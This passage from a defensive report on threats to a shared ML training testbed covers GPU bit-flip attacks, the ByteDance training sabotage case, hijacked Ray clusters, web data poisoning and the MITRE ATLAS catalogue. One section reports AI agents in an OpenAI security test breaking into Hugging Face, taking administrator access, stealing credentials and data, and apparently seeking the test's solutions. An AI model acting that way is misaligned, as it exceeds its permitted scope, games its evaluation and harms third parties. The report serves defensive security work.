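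ECC stops this attack by correcting single flipped bits. On the A6000, it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. An operator can also give each tenant a separate section of the GPU's memory or a whole GPU.

### The 2026 successor

Other teams soon used flipped bits to take over whole systems instead of damaging models, but turning on ECC still stopped these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC. Its improved method caused about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with ECC off, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer.

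With so many flips, some fall close enough together that ECC fails. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a different single-bit error, which the hardware then "corrects" by changing a fourth bit, without any warning. With ECC on, an attack on four sections of the A6000's memory produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. Each detected error stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. The attack caused about one an hour, enough to keep a shared GPU out of service for more than five hours a day.

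Lin and colleagues also gained full administrator rights on the computer that contained the card, with ECC on. After about four days of preparation, they corrupted the tables that the GPU uses to find data in memory. A fellow tenant who did this would become an insider with operator rights, but they showed the attack on a machine with one user, not on a shared service.

The attack caused no bit flips on the other GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, including newer workstation models and cards with the high-bandwidth memory used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100. An operator should therefore first check which cards a testbed has. For affected cards, the researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory chips that track how often each row is accessed. Meanwhile, an operator can watch for a sudden rise in the count of corrected errors, although the count becomes unreliable after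 a few thousand.

### Tests that also changed a model

Nearly all these tests prove access, but few of them followed it through to a changed model.

| Test | Access shown | Was a model trained or altered? |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains (Carlini and colleagues) | Control of images that people still download | Yes, trained on a private copy with 1,000 images replaced |
| Wikipedia snapshots (Carlini and colleagues) | Estimated from past edits | No |
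| Hub scans (Ali and Case) | Malicious files available to the public | No, the files ran code on the user's computer |
| Container registries (Oliveira and Fiser) | Reading, and apparently writing | Altered only in a mock-up |
| Microsoft storage and Hugging Face (Wiz) | Write access to model storage, and access across tenants | No |
| LeftoverLocals (Sorensen and Khlaaf) | Reading another user's data | No |
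| GPUHammer (Lin and colleagues) | Changing another user's memory | Yes, altered the weights of running models |
| GPUThor (Lin and colleagues) | Administrator rights on the host | No |

In both tests with a "yes", the researchers attacked their own models. No test tracked poisoned data from a real public source into a model trained by an unsuspecting group, which would have been hard to do ethically. An operator who wants to estimate that risk has to combine these results with the laboratory experiments, and the estimate is less reliable when their settings differ. For example, Carlini and colleagues showed that image lists were open to tampering, but that is weak evidence about a testbed whose notes come directly from hospitals. The hub scans are the only tests here that found harmful files from apparently real attackers, and those files were designed to attack the user's computer, not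 to change the model's behaviour.

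## Reported incidents of sabotage, intrusion and poisoning

Security tests show what an attacker could reach, and incident reports can show what someone did with such access to people who had not agreed to a test. The reports are less orderly evidence because nobody decided in advance what to measure, the logs have gaps, and the victim and the accused may give incompatible accounts. The ByteDance case most resembles an attack inside a testbed, because the accused shared machines and storage with the colleagues whose training failed.

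### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and publicly confirmed the dismissal that October. The company accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to the translation quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. It denied any effect on commercial projects, online services or its large models, and called some of the circulating claims "seriously exaggerated".

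The most dramatic figures came from messages in several WeChat groups rather than from the company, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy*. The messages alleged that malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. When ByteDance sued in November 2024, it asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The damages sought were a small fraction of the rumoured losses, though a damages claim need not cover everything a company lost.

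The court of first instance ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. According to Huxiu's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), the court rejected the 8-million-yuan claim for wrongful damage and the demand for an apology. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Press reports say the intern also forfeited all his internship pay. He describes the 500,000 yuan as three years of that pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited pay.

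The intern, Tian Keyu, has since become well known as the first author of a prize-winning paper and the founder of a start-up valued at $200 million. In 2024 he denied the accusations and blamed another intern for the training failures. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he admitted interfering with a colleague's experiments. He said he had intervened about five times over roughly ten days, using a program written with GPT's help to stop the colleague's jobs or make them hang. He said the colleague had been taking other people's computing time and stopping their programs, and that complaints to a manager had achieved nothing. He denies wanting the computing time for himself. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that he hoped to free it for other researchers.

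Former colleagues published a much more serious account on the same day as the podcast. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises it and warns that these are one side's claims, which Tian had not yet answered. They say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 graphics processors. The project trained on numerical descriptions of text, which another model had calculated in advance, and the team kept them in shared storage. Somebody allegedly scrambled these descriptions but preserved their overall size, so automatic checks did not flag the change. The model produced blotches of colour, and its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. Training recovered only after he downloaded fresh copies from the original public source and locked the permissions. Months later, the team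 found the apparent cause in the history of code changes.

That would be a crude form of data poisoning that required only write access to a shared directory. The colleagues allege that the sabotage then moved to Goku, a video-generation project running on hundreds of processors, where it also affected the training itself. They describe code that repeated some training records many times and omitted others, and code that occasionally made a processor adjust its copy of the model in the wrong direction. Other changes allegedly hid abnormal values from the team's monitoring screens. Training broke down every two or three days at first, and later every two or three hours. From May to July, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the fault.

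The engineers had good reason to suspect the hardware. In a run across a hundred machines, one would produce absurd values but then behave normally when they tested it alone. Tian attended the daily meetings where they discussed what they had ruled out and what they would check next, and the colleagues believe the saboteur used this information to stay ahead of them. Most laboratory tests of defences do not give the attacker this kind of information.

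On 30 July, partly by luck, an engineer inspecting a machine that kept failing found that somebody had altered its copy of PyTorch, the AI library. Login records reportedly showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in. When asked why, Tian said he had logged in to study the code. The next day, the team found scripts in his personal directory that it matched to the earlier faults. Some of them allegedly changed a file and then restored its original modification date, so a search for recently changed files would have missed the alteration. Comparing the installed copy of PyTorch with the official release would have revealed it.

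If the records are genuine, they are strong evidence of unauthorised access to one machine and of a wider plan than Tian admits. They don't prove that he caused every breakdown in those months, because large training runs also fail without sabotage. ifeng Tech, whose article Huxiu republished, confirmed that the three people who signed the account had been interns at ByteDance. Two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This makes it likely that the document came from people who were there, but it is not an independent examination of the code.

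Accounts also differ on how long the alleged campaign lasted. Anonymous former colleagues quoted by ChinaTalk in 2024 wrote that it lasted "at least 2 months", about half the period given in the later account, but said this was only what they could trace at the time. They also accused Tian of altering colleagues' model weights. The court reportedly based its ruling on breach of contract and did not settle which technical account is right.

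### Hijacked Ray clusters

Outsiders can gain similar power over a cluster without an inside contact. Ray is an open-source program that distributes AI work over many machines. By default, it did not require a password to submit jobs, because its developer, Anyscale, expected people to run it only inside a trusted network. Many users put it on the public internet anyway. In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using these exposed clusters for about seven months, and named the campaign ShadowRay.

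Anyone who can submit a job to an unprotected Ray cluster can run code on it. In a testbed, that access is close to an insider's operator rights. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mostly used the processors to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also reach database passwords, access keys for cloud services and tokens for sites such as Hugging Face. Oligo warned that the attackers could have tampered with models during training, but it did not document a case in which they had.

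Ray's missing password check had an entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2023-48022), but Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, calling it a deliberate design choice. As a result, some security scanners did not warn about it, and administrators had no patch to install. The immediate remedy was to take the interface off the internet, and Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster was reachable from outside.

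Oligo described a second wave in November 2025, in which attackers used compromised clusters to attack others. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. These servers were not necessarily compromised. Miners have a financial reason to leave the victim's work running, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a saboteur would do with the same access.

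### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an OpenAI security test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were based on an internal research model and, to a lesser extent, on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies believe the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

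The agents started as outsiders using other people's accounts. One found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. The agents then used uploaded datasets as their entry point. Hugging Face automatically processes datasets so that visitors can preview them, and specially constructed ones made its servers disclose internal files and later run the agents' commands. Wiz's researchers had reached the site's internal systems in 2024 with an uploaded model. A testbed that automatically previews, converts or checks its members' datasets has the same kind of entry point.

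According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker process to having administrative access across several clusters. This moved them from the position of a contributing member to that of an insider with operator rights.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery of the incident to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company did not yet know whose agents were involved. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials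 in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI identified its own role later. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One was an alert on 27 June that responders traced to the same kind of test. The staff on duty advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

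### What the agents read and what they changed

Hugging Face later made its public account of the customer data more cautious. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an earlier version in which the agents had accessed a set of test solutions stored in five datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the corrected wording, that the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" to the tests. Hugging Face identified no other customer content that the agents had accessed. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

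Hugging Face's count of five datasets covers only customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. They encrypted a smaller private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Other agents copied small numbers of rows from protected datasets. The rows and files OpenAI lists may all come from the five datasets Hugging Face counted, but the two descriptions do not match item by item.

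Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The agents did change one private source-code repository. They opened a draft proposal to add their change to the main code and triggered the automatic tests, which ran a small program that contacted an outside server. The proposal was closed without being merged, and the change never reached the production system.

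They also wrote to public parts of the site, creating malicious datasets, using one public dataset to pass commands to servers they controlled, and repurposing another to store private data. OpenAI does not describe this as altering anyone's training records. But if the repurposed dataset belonged to an ordinary user, a group that downloaded it automatically would have received files the owner had not put there.

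Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, distinguishes having write access from publishing a change. The agents obtained permission to write to some repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but one object the agents opened contained 136 keys. Hugging Face found that nobody used the access to publish altered software. This negative finding is less certain than a positive one would be, because it depends on the logs and machines the company examined, though the company had good reason to look closely, since altered software would have put its customers at risk.

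Agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. From 9 July, they replaced a trusted container image in an internal cache with one they controlled, so that a target machine in the test would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had loaded the replacement. Oliveira and Fiser had demonstrated a similar substitution in a mock-up, but this one happened in a working research environment, and the attackers were jobs that the operator itself had started.

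Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and advised users to replace theirs. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI stopped the test, removed the agents' administrator accounts and rebuilt the compromised systems. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

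Outside evidence supports part of this account. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects that a threat-intelligence team catalogued in two public repositories the agents had used for storage. Some were stolen files with their contents largely intact. The article appears to be sponsored, and the uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about four and a half days. However, the team collected the material while the agents were active, without relying on either company's logs.

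### False news and the Pravda network

An attacker who wants to influence many models at once can publish text and wait for crawlers to collect it. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages, may be doing this. Its sites attract few human readers but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were intended for AI models and called the practice "LLM grooming".

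NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Some answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that those chatbots found them through live web search. A chatbot can repeat an article it finds this way even if its training data contained nothing from the site.

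Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, with little evidence of successful manipulation. Part of the difference arises because NewsGuard asked specifically about stories known to come from the network, so its 33% does not describe how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the news.

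Neither study can show what the models learned in training. Researchers could test this by asking the same model the same questions with search switched off, and comparing its answers with those of a model trained before the articles appeared. An effect on training is plausible for obscure subjects, as in the rare-drug example. The remedy depends on whether the false claims come from search or training. A chatbot's provider can exclude an unreliable site from search results immediately, but may need to train the model further to correct false claims it has learned.

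### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain, an anti-AI tool introduced earlier, openly say they want to damage AI models. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted text, including code with small errors. The Register reported on the campaign in January 2026, relying on an anonymous organiser who claimed to work for a large US technology company. The organisers were encouraged by research showing that a few hundred documents can poison models of every size tested.

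That research does not support the campaign's aim very well. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a single trigger, but the campaign's thousands of different programming errors share no trigger, and correct code in the training data contradicts them. The general damage the campaign seeks depends on the poisoned share of the data, so it would probably need far more material to make a large model noticeably worse.

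No public evidence shows that Poison Fountain has degraded a model. To demonstrate an effect, somebody would have to find its output in a training set after filtering, then compare the resulting model with one trained without it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traces the output only as far as Common Crawl, before developers filter it for training. A small testbed model trained on code from a few participating websites might be more exposed than a commercial model, because the corrupted files would be a larger share of its data.

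### The cases compared

| Case | Attacker's position | What the attacker took or altered | How it came to light | Who attests to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Fellow tenant with access to shared storage | Admitted: stopping a colleague's jobs. Alleged: altering data, library code and training updates | An engineer inspected a failing machine | The company, the accused, former colleagues, and press reports of a ruling under appeal |
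| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Outsider with near-operator rights | Took computing time and could reach credentials; no documented change to a model | A security company investigated exposed clusters | Oligo Security |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Outsider with exposed user accounts, later operator rights | Took credentials, private code and data; changed one private repository without a merge | Hugging Face's monitoring, then an alert at OpenAI | Both companies, and partly a threat-intelligence team |
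| Pravda network | Outside data supplier | Added false articles to the web; effect on training disputed | Researchers studied the sites and tested chatbots | NewsGuard and academic researchers |
| Poison Fountain | Outside data supplier | Offered corrupted text and code to crawlers; no demonstrated effect on a model | The organisers publicised it | The organisers and the press |

None of these cases includes a confirmed backdoor in a model that other people used. Such backdoors may be rare, but they are also much less likely to be noticed than the incidents above. Crashed training runs, cryptocurrency miners and thousands of rapid commands attract attention, whereas a model with a well-made backdoor passes its tests. Even the crude sabotage alleged at ByteDance went unnoticed by a team of professional engineers for more than four months.

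Organisations also have little reason to publish what they find. A company may fear for its reputation, and a university group that suspects a poisoned dataset may delete it and train again. Suppose attackers poisoned 100 models, and the victims noticed 5% of the cases and reported one in five of those. The public record would contain one incident. Nobody knows the real detection and reporting rates, so an operator cannot calculate how often attacks happen from the number of reports.

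People who report an incident usually have something to gain or lose. ByteDance had customers to reassure, and Tian has investors and a pending appeal. His former colleagues lost months of work, and they urge investors in their document to check his record. OpenAI and Hugging Face each described failures of their own security, which makes their admissions more credible than their reassurances. Their separate investigations also found the same stolen credentials, a match neither company could have produced alone.

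Early reports can contain honest mistakes. By the end of July, Hugging Face had corrected the reported length of the intrusion and the description of the five datasets. It had also withdrawn a suggestion that the maintainers of the ExploitGym test had run the outside system the agents worked through. An unknown third party had set up that system and left it open to the internet.

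## Catalogues of attack techniques and how a testbed uses them

Each incident report describes one event in its own vocabulary, so an operator who has read many still has to work out which attacks could happen on a different platform. Catalogues of attack techniques help with this by giving each method one name, collecting known cases and listing possible defences. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, the catalogue mentioned in earlier sections.

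### From the 2020 threat matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart of attacks on machine learning. It was modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what attackers do inside ordinary computer networks. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021, and 14 of its 16 original tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE (2021). The table compares ATLAS at that launch with the figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and a count of the entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the official data file for July 2026.

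| | June 2021 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | None listed | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | About 57 |

The last figure comes from a training company's guide, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). The guide also gives 35 mitigations, the catalogue's total before MITRE added two in late July, so the number of case studies may have been slightly higher by the end of that month.

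The number of techniques and sub-techniques in MITRE ATLAS grew by 59% in ten months, from 112 to 178, but this does not mean that attacks on training data became more common. Most of the 15 entries that MITRE added in September 2025 concern AI agents, and some later changes only rearranged older material. For example, the July 2026 file no longer contains technique AML.T0019, "Publish Poisoned Datasets", and the subject is now sub-technique AML.T0115.000. Testbed records that cite ATLAS numbers should therefore identify the release.

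A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Mitigations are defences, and MITRE links each one to particular techniques with a short explanation of how it should help. Case studies describe individual attacks and match their steps to techniques.

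The website owner's attack on the rare-drug notes would span four ATLAS tactics in sequence. Publishing the poisoned notes falls under Resource Development, because the attacker is preparing material. When a group imports them, the attacker gains Initial Access through AI Supply Chain Compromise. Training on them is Training Data Poisoning, which MITRE places under Persistence, and the resulting wrong answers fall under Impact.

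### Maturity grades

Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques one of three maturity grades. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, such as a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

One case is enough for a grade, so a technique used once in 2016 has the same grade as one that criminals use every week. The definitions also don't cover defences, so a technique remains "realized" even if every current product blocks it.

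A general technique can have a higher grade than some of its sub-techniques. MITRE grades "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts" and its sub-techniques for models and agent tools as realized, but it grades the sub-technique for datasets as only demonstrated. An operator who reads only the general entry would overestimate the evidence about datasets.

Grades can also become outdated. In the July file, the ATLAS entry for taking over a machine through malicious models or data has the grade "feasible", and MITRE last changed that entry in May 2026. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with malicious datasets, seems to justify a higher grade, although MITRE would first have to decide whether agents that escaped from a company's security test count as a real attacker.

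### The entry for poisoned training data

The entry most relevant to a testbed is AML.T0020, "Training Data Poisoning", formerly called "Poison Training Data". MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, a page in a separate catalogue of defences, still has the old definition. That definition is mainly about backdoors, in which an attacker changes data or labels to plant a weakness that a trigger activates later.

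The current definition is much broader. It covers fine-tuning as well as initial training, and an attacker may add, remove or modify records, alter labels, or interfere with how a project collects data or feedback. The possible results include targeted errors, unsafe behaviour and generally poor performance, as well as backdoors. The rare-drug attack fits this definition much better because it has no trigger. The definition also covers an insider who deletes the genuine notes about the drug.

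MITRE places the technique only under Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold in a system. This suits a backdoor, which remains in the model after the poisoned data is gone, but suits the rare-drug attack less well because that attacker only wants wrong answers. ATLAS has separate entries under Impact for damage to models and datasets, but an operator who looked only at Impact would miss AML.T0020.

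The mitigations linked to AML.T0020 include cleaning the training data, testing the finished model and running red-team exercises. They do not include "Verify AI Artifacts", which means comparing a file's checksum with the original. MITRE links that mitigation to compromised data from suppliers, but it would also have revealed the alleged scrambling of stored data at ByteDance. An operator should therefore also read the mitigations for related techniques.

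### The incidents behind the grades

MITRE grades Training Data Poisoning as realized, and two of its case studies describe real incidents that would justify this grade. In one, from 2020, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Some variants could not run but were still classified as the same ransomware. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown.

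The other case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so a coordinated group of users sent it abusive messages until it produced similar ones. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

In both cases, the attackers used a channel that was open to almost anyone, which puts them in the position of an outside data supplier. The cases are good evidence that people will poison an open channel if they can. They are much weaker evidence about a dataset whose contributors have named accounts, and neither attacker had to stay undetected for long.

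MITRE gives "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets" the lower grade of "demonstrated". That fits the expired-domain test by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned only a private copy of a dataset. The malicious datasets that agents uploaded to Hugging Face don't change the grade, because the agents used them to attack the servers that processed them, and the ATLAS entry covers data intended for training. Poison Fountain is a harder case because its organisers publish corrupted text for AI crawlers. MITRE could reasonably raise the grade on that basis, even though nobody has shown that the text affects a model.

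"Poison AI Model" is also graded only as demonstrated. Its definition includes training a model on poisoned data, as happened to Tay. If Tay supports the higher grade for Training Data Poisoning, it should arguably support the same grade here. The difference probably reflects how MITRE's editors filed the case, so an operator should not give much weight to a one-step gap between similar entries.

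The label "incident" also requires caution, because it can cover a case with no reported misuse. Of the first 16 case studies in the file, MITRE classes 11 as exercises and 5 as incidents. One of the five incidents concerns Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that left its code repository open to anyone who registered an account. Security researchers gained access, and the summary describes how an attacker could have misused the training data but does not report that anyone did.

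### A threat model for the example testbed

A threat model is a structured account of what an operator wants to protect, who might attack it and how. MITRE added a procedure for building one in July 2026, as part of its mitigation "AI Red Team". The operator first describes the system and its users, then maps its data flows and the trust boundaries between its parts. The operator next describes the attackers' goals, knowledge and access, uses ATLAS to find techniques that fit the system and these attackers, and ranks the resulting attacks by likelihood and severity.

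The example testbed has five main assets:

- the common dataset of one million notes, with its labels
- the models in the registry, including the pretrained model that most groups start from
- the cluster's storage and training jobs
- the finished model that sorts notes into "urgent" and "routine"
- the accounts, logs and provenance records on which all the other checks depend

The table matches each of the four attacker positions to one or two writing attacks, with MITRE's grades in brackets.

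| Position | Techniques | Some linked mitigations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data supplier | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (demonstrated); Training Data Poisoning (realized) | Sanitize Training Data | Poisoned notes that resemble honest ones can pass a filter |
| Contributing member | Training Data Poisoning (realized); Poison AI Model, through federated updates (demonstrated) | Sanitize Training Data; Validate AI Model | No mitigation covers how a server should combine updates |
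| Fellow tenant | Unsafe AI Artifacts (realized) | Vulnerability Scanning; Restrict Library Loading | No specific technique covers leaks or bit flips on a shared GPU |
| Insider with operator rights | Manipulate AI Model (realized) | Code Signing; Validate AI Model | The insider may hold the signing key and control the logs |

The operator has to interpret the mitigations, including those for access control. ATLAS advises letting only approved users access training data. This helps against strangers and perhaps fellow tenants, but not against contributing members, who are already approved. The operator has to decide separately whether members should be able to edit each other's records or only add their own.

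Code signing has a similar limit. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a model since its owner signed it. MITRE links this mitigation to Poison AI Model, but a signature doesn't show whether the model was trained on poisoned data before it was signed.

An operator can also consult a separate MITRE catalogue for insider threats, the Insider Threat TTP (tactics, techniques and procedures) Knowledge Base. CTID, a MITRE centre, expanded it with detection tools and observable signs of insider activity. In 2026, the centre planned to study how to tell when an insider is using an ordinary action, such as compressing files, for a malicious purpose. ByteDance's engineers faced this problem when Tian said he had logged in to a failing machine to study its code.

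Attacks that read data need their own part of the threat model. ATLAS places membership inference, reconstruction of training records and model extraction under the tactic Exfiltration. Suggested defences include returning less detailed answers and limiting queries. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or that run on an offline copy of the model. Offline copies are an important exception in the example testbed because any member can download models from the registry and query them at home without a limit.

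ATLAS gives no likelihoods for the final ranking, and its grades help little because every position in the table has at least one realized technique, so the operator has to rely on local facts. If twelve of the twenty groups import notes from the web, poisoned web data may come first, especially because a wrong "routine" could delay a patient's treatment. Bit flips on GPUs might come last if the cluster has only cards on which the known attacks failed. A testbed with other hardware and no web data could reasonably reverse this order.

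### Planning a test

For Training Data Poisoning, MITRE suggests adding controlled poisoned records to a realistic data pipeline and checking whether the testbed can trace, detect and remove them. To test the website owner's attack, for example, the operator's test team could make an isolated copy of the dataset and training system and submit 500 poisoned notes from a fictional supplier. The usual reviewers would handle these notes with other imports, without knowing which are part of the test.

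The team should set its measures of success before it starts. MITRE recommends one set for the effect on the model and another for the effect on the whole system. For the first, the team could measure how often the model labels urgent notes about the rare drug as "routine". For the second, the team could record whether the filter flagged the supplier, whether provenance records led to all 500 notes and how long it took to restore a clean model.

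If a clean model gets 5% of urgent notes about the drug wrong, the standard error with 100 test notes is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a rise to 30% would be unmistakable. The team should collect or write new notes for this test rather than take them from the 200 honest ones in the dataset. Removing 100 of those would raise the attacker's share of training notes about the drug from 71% to 83% and make the attack look more effective than it is.

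The team should also train several models with different random seeds, some with the poisoned notes and some with harmless notes in their place. Chance can decide whether an attack works, as Pallakonda and colleagues found, so a single failed attack would prove little. Detection results are uncertain too. If the reviewers catch all ten of ten independent test batches, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. That figure applies only to the kind of poison the team wrote.

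A test can contaminate a testbed. MITRE advises teams to agree on permitted accounts and data, conditions for stopping, and rules for handling evidence. It also advises them to remove test accounts and altered data afterwards. In a shared dataset, another group might copy the test notes before the team deletes them, so each note's provenance record should also identify it as a test, in a field that reviewers can't see during the exercise.

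Two smaller tests would cover other assets. In the first, the team puts made-up patient numbers into the training data and tries to recover them from the finished model. In the second, it uploads a harmlessly modified model to the registry and checks whether anyone notices before another group uses it. MITRE suggests tests of both kinds, but the operator has to decide what result is good enough to release a model.

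### Other catalogues and what they record

The Tay incident appears in several catalogues. ATLAS includes it as a case study, the AI Vulnerability Database lists it as a vulnerability, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, records it as incident 6. These projects record different things, so an operator cannot add up their entries to count the attacks that have occurred.

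The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other reports by event. It includes accidents and misuse as well as deliberate attacks, so it is useful for learning what kinds of harm have followed from AI systems. However, many entries lack the technical detail needed for readers to work out how to prevent a repeat.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An operator can use it to describe an attack precisely or to find a class of attack that nobody at the testbed has considered. It is a better guide to the research literature than ATLAS, but it does not record what particular attackers did.

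The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, writes guidance for software developers. Its best-known AI document is a list of ten major risks in applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition includes data and model poisoning, as well as "unbounded consumption", in which requests use excessive computing power or money. The list is short enough to use easily in a design meeting, but it covers finished applications more than shared training data.

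| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Most useful to a testbed for |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique, mitigation or case study | Matching possible attacks to defences and tests |
| NIST's taxonomy | A class of attack or defence | Precise terms and a check for missing classes |
| OWASP's top ten | A risk in an application | A quick review of a product's design |
| AI Incident Database | An event and the reports about it | Examples of actual harm |

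The operator of the example testbed could use NIST's terms to define the attack on the rare-drug notes, take a sequence of techniques and a test from ATLAS, and search the AI Incident Database for comparable failures. OWASP's list would become useful when a group builds an application around the finished model.

### Gaps, missing measurements and MITRE's response

The threat model revealed gaps in ATLAS. None of its 37 mitigations is devoted to differential privacy, partitioned training or the safe combination of federated updates, although these are among the few defences with proven limits on how much poisoning can affect a model. One mitigation combines several models, but MITRE designed it to counter misleading inputs and does not link it to Training Data Poisoning.

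The catalogue also has thin coverage of conventional computer attacks. Only four of the 101 techniques come under Privilege Escalation, the tactic for gaining higher-level permissions. This is partly deliberate, since ATT&CK already covers such attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ATT&CK's section on business networks in October 2026. A testbed needs both catalogues, because an intruder who steals an administrator's password can poison a dataset without using any technique specific to AI.

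ATT&CK also has 703 detection strategies, which describe how defenders can spot attacks on business networks. The ATLAS entry for Training Data Poisoning has no equivalent. An operator can learn from the entry that poisoned data is a threat, and from its linked mitigations that filtering might help, but not which measurements would reveal an attack in progress.

A more serious weakness is that ATLAS does not measure how well its mitigations work. It states only that testing a finished model can "help increase confidence" that nobody has poisoned it, and how much confidence depends on the test. In the rare-drug example, an ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the attack, while a test on 100 notes about the drug would probably detect it. Both would count as the same mitigation, so an operator who marks a technique as "covered" because a linked mitigation is in place may have very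 little protection.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, does not link Poison Training Data to any defences. It connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or user accounts, and it lists no such objects for this technique. *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, the corresponding D3FEND page for published data, has the same gap. Both pages carry requests for contributions and still use names no longer used in ATLAS, so at least this part of D3FEND is out of date.

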